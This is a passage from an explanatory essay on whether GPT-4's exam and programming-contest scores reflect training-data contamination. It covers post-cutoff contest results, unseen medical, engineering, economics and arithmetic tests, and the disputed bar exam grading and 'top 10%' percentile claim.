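The size of the effect varied widely. One DeepSeek model scored about 60 percent on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about zero on those from September. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, also did much worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff in late 2023. But on AtCoder, scores stayed fairly steady for all models. If the effect differs this much between two programming websites, its size on Codeforces is a poor guide to its size on a law exam. GPT-4 Turbo's scores hardly changed over the period, but its training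 data ended in April 2023, so all the problems should have been new to it.

Model developers have since adopted the practice. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, rates a new model on 40 Codeforces contests from January to July 2025. The contests must come after the model's training cutoff, not just be recent, since a model released in 2026 may have trained on problems from 2025.

Current models do far better on new contest problems than GPT-4 did. In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from programming olympiads between 2023 and 2025, taking the best of eight attempts at each problem. GPT-5 outperformed about 82 percent of the human contestants on average and reached an estimated Codeforces rating of 2414. GPT-4's rating was 392. The two ratings are not strictly comparable because the contests and scoring methods differ, but the improvement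 is large. Zou and colleagues found little relationship between a problem's date and how well models did on it.

An AI system called Ultra-CC has since beaten every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming competition for school students. During the 2026 contest, it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It worked under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the contestants, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). Because Ultra-CC competed live, its training data could hardly have included the problems.

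However, Ultra-CC's developers had trained it for programming competitions and adapted it to this one. In later runs without those adaptations, it still averaged about 522 points. Its competition training resembles the exam-specific training that OpenAI said GPT-4 did not receive, but contamination played no part in the result.

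## Unseen exams and what exam scores measure

GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems from after its training cutoff than on older ones. To check whether this also happens on written exams, researchers need questions that GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen because they are recent, newly written or behind a paywall. The tests below used such questions, and GPT-4's scores mostly did not drop.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4's score | For comparison |
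|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing, self-assessments (paywalled) | 2,173 | 86.7% | Pass mark about 60% |
| US medical licensing, sample exam (paywalled) | 376 | 86.7% | Pass mark about 60% |
| German medical licensing, April 2022 | 315 | 91% | About 82% on two other German exams |
| JEE Advanced 2023, for Indian engineering colleges | 65 | 0.338 out of 1 | 0.396 on the 2016–2022 exams |
| Bryan Caplan's economics midterm | 6 | 74 / 90 | An A started at 50 |
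| GSM1k, school arithmetic | 1,205 | 92.3% | 91.1% on GSM-8K |

### Medical licensing exams

The largest of these tests used practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass before they can practise without supervision. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), by four researchers at Microsoft and one at OpenAI, used two sets of official questions bought from the body that runs the exam. GPT-4 scored 86.7 percent on both sets when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, and about 84 percent without them. GPT-3.5 scored 54 and 59 percent with the samples.

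Nori and colleagues also tested for memorization by prompting GPT-4 to regenerate the text of a question and measuring how closely the result matched the original. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4 produced a 99 percent match 17 percent of the time. On the medical questions, it never produced a match as high as 50 percent. They point out that a match is good evidence of memorization, but the lack of one does not prove that the model never saw the question. A model might remember an answer without being able to recite the question, and students can post paywalled questions on forums.

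OpenAI also gave them access to the pre-RLHF version of GPT-4, which generally scored 3 to 5 percent higher than the released model. This is modest further evidence that OpenAI did not use RLHF to coach GPT-4 for exams.

*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* covers three German medical licensing exams. GPT-4 had its best score on the April 2022 exam, held seven months after the model's training cutoff, although students found all three about equally hard. GPT-3.5 also had its best score on that exam, so the questions may have been easier for language models.

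### An entrance exam, a midterm and school arithmetic

JEE Advanced is the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 515 problems from the 2016 to 2023 exams. The 2023 exam came out in June 2023, so that version could not have trained on it. They had GPT-4 answer each problem eight times and combined the answers by vote. The combined answers averaged 0.338 marks per problem on the 2023 exam and 0.396 on the earlier exams, where 1 is full marks.

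A gap of this size could easily be chance, since there are only 65 problems from 2023 and the standard error of the difference is about 0.06. Arora and colleagues also note that some of the earlier exams were easier. But their comparison group includes the 2022 exam, which GPT-4 probably hadn't seen either, and this would hide part of any contamination effect. Arora and colleagues also left out the 37 questions from 2023 that contained images. Memorization may therefore have helped slightly, but the effect would be much smaller than the fall on easy Codeforces problems.

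Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had seen his old exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he describes giving it the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams. For one question, GPT-4 had to work out how large a population must be before the costs of fighting a pandemic outweigh the benefits. It set up the inequality correctly and arrived at 80 million people. It scored 74 out of 90 on the exam, the highest in the class.

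The exam had only six questions, and Caplan graded the answers himself, knowing they came from GPT-4. Some readers found his grading arbitrary and objected that he took off points when answers disagreed with his politics. One question was about an essay he had already published, so the essay may have been in GPT-4's training data even though the question was new.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful comparison of old and new questions. Its new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote to match GSM-8K, a public benchmark. OpenAI had included some of GSM-8K's training problems in GPT-4's pre-training. When other people were shown five problems, they picked out the one new problem 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected by chance. People also solved slightly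 more of the new problems in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07), so the new set may be slightly easier.

GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent on the new problems and 91.1 percent on the old ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The method can detect memorization, since one of the other models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. But it can't measure how much GPT-4 gained from practice on this type of problem, because such practice would help equally with both sets. The problems also test school arithmetic, which is very different from what professional exams test.

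### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre, tested GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which has three parts. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test.

| Part | Source of the questions | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | Past exams, sold as a practice test | 157 / 200 |
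| Six essay questions | July 2022 exam | 84 / 120 |
| Two practical writing tasks | July 2022 exam | 56 / 80 |

The total is 297, one point below the score OpenAI reported. States that use the exam require between 260 and 273 points to pass.

Half of the exam's points came from old multiple-choice questions, although Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred from the involvement of Casetext and CodeX that the exam was new. OpenAI ran its substring match on all the questions and flagged none. The essays and writing tasks probably weren't flagged because they were too recent, dating from July 2022. The multiple-choice questions may not have been flagged because the examiners sell them instead of posting them online, but the check would also have missed reworded copies. Memorization could therefore have raised the multiple-choice score, but it is very unlikely to explain the 140 points from the July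 2022 questions.

Katz and colleagues made the written parts easier for GPT-4 than for a human candidate. They split each question into its subquestions, gave these to GPT-4 one at a time, and lightly edited the wording of the essay questions. They had found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers this way.

### The comparison group behind "top 10%"

OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, the legal scholar Eric Martínez tried to find the source. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, and Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

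Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4 ranks lower when compared with a stronger group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
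| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th–48th | about 69th | about 15th |

For the two estimates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. He doubled the official average for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part, 143.8, to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then calculated the standard deviation from the pass rate in New York, using σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average and *z* is the standard normal value for the share of candidates who failed. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark.

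Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile on the whole exam among those who passed, but his results section puts it at the 45th. The lower figure fits his method better. If a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile, the standard deviation must be about 34, which puts GPT-4 at about the 45th or 46th percentile among those who passed.

Of these percentiles, the July figure is based on the fairest reading of "test takers" and the one in the last row is more relevant to a comparison with practising lawyers, but neither supports "top 10%".

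Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent, close to the 75.7 percent that Katz and colleagues had found. It scored 70.9 percent when simply instructed to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included sample questions and explanations. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles, although the model's training was the same.

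He was less confident in the essay score. Two of the paper's authors had graded the answers, without the official scoring guides or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's answers with "good" answers published by Maryland, but nobody knows what scores those answers had received. The graders also knew which answers were GPT-4's. If they scored GPT-4 nine points too high, its rank on the written parts would fall to the 31st percentile among July candidates.

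Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading, but say that they graded conservatively, that other readers gave samples of the answers equal or higher marks, and that they published all the answers so that readers could judge them. They add that GPT-4 would probably have passed even with a much lower score on the written parts. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed. It scored 297 points, 24 more than it needed in Arizona, which has the highest pass mark.

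Martínez's objections concern the ranking and the essay grading, not contamination. He took his multiple-choice questions from official material that was on sale, so his result confirms GPT-4's score but can't show whether it had seen the questions before.

### Whether exams measure the same thing in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4's exam scores would be weak evidence of its ability to do professional work even if it had never seen any of the questions. Professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. Martínez similarly says that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open.

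Narayanan and Kapoor also describe memorization as a spectrum. GPT-4's training text is so large that it will include something close to most exam questions, so the model can succeed with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Such reasoning may not be enough for a lawyer's work, such as analysing a new court ruling that nobody has written about yet. They point out that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's job. Training on other exam questions could therefore make a model look more useful than it is, even if none of those questions appear on the test.

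The linguist Emily Bender has argued that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. A person who passes the bar exam has usually spent at least seven years in higher education and learned many skills that the exam does not test. Employers can rely on this connection between passing the exam and having those other skills in people, but nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

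Narayanan and Kapoor cite an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as a sign of shallow reasoning. She changed some details of a business-school exam question in a way that would not confuse a person, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. But a reader commented under their article that GPT-4 had answered the same altered question correctly every time in a brief experiment. The example is therefore no longer evidence against GPT-4, though one question doesn't show how well it handles rewording in general.

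The tests on unseen exams offer better support for their argument. Of the American medical questions, 363 referred to an image or chart that the researchers did not show GPT-4. It still answered 70 percent of these correctly in one set and 80 percent in the other. In the example Nori and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 worked out the likely diagnosis from the patient's history without seeing the photograph. This is a legitimate way to answer an exam question, but it means the score is weak evidence of whether the model can interpret a photograph. Arora and colleagues checked GPT-4's working on 100 JEE Advanced problems and found that the reasoning was wrong in seven of its 27 correct answers.

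GPT-4's score on one part of the bar exam is evidence against the argument, because it suggests that the model could do more than recall what it had read. In the two practical writing tasks, candidates receive a case file and a small library of laws from a fictional state, and must write a memo using only that material. Recalled law helps little and can mislead. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle, but they gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6, the same as on the essays. However, their grading has the weaknesses that Martínez identified, and the tasks make up only a fifth of the exam.

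A high score on an unseen exam therefore shows that a model can apply what it has learned to new questions of a familiar type, which it could not do with memorized answers alone. Scores on unseen exams also allow a fair comparison between two models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without any assumption about what the exam measures in people. They do not show how a model would perform in a job, where tasks are longer and do not come with four possible answers. The medical licensing exam includes 13 simulated cases in which candidates manage a patient's care, but Nori and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on those. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer studies of professionals who use these tools in their work.

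### What OpenAI has said about later contests

OpenAI has since made similar claims about contests whose problems did not exist when it trained its models. In July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. He credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, rather than a narrow method built for the task. The next month, OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where its system scored high enough for a gold medal.

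The dates of these contests all but rule out contamination, which OpenAI's 2023 statement did not. Wei's statement also claims more than "no specific training", because it covers the method as a whole. But neither 2025 statement rules out practice on earlier olympiad problems during general training in mathematics or programming. The informatics statement is especially close to the 2023 one and also doesn't define "specific".
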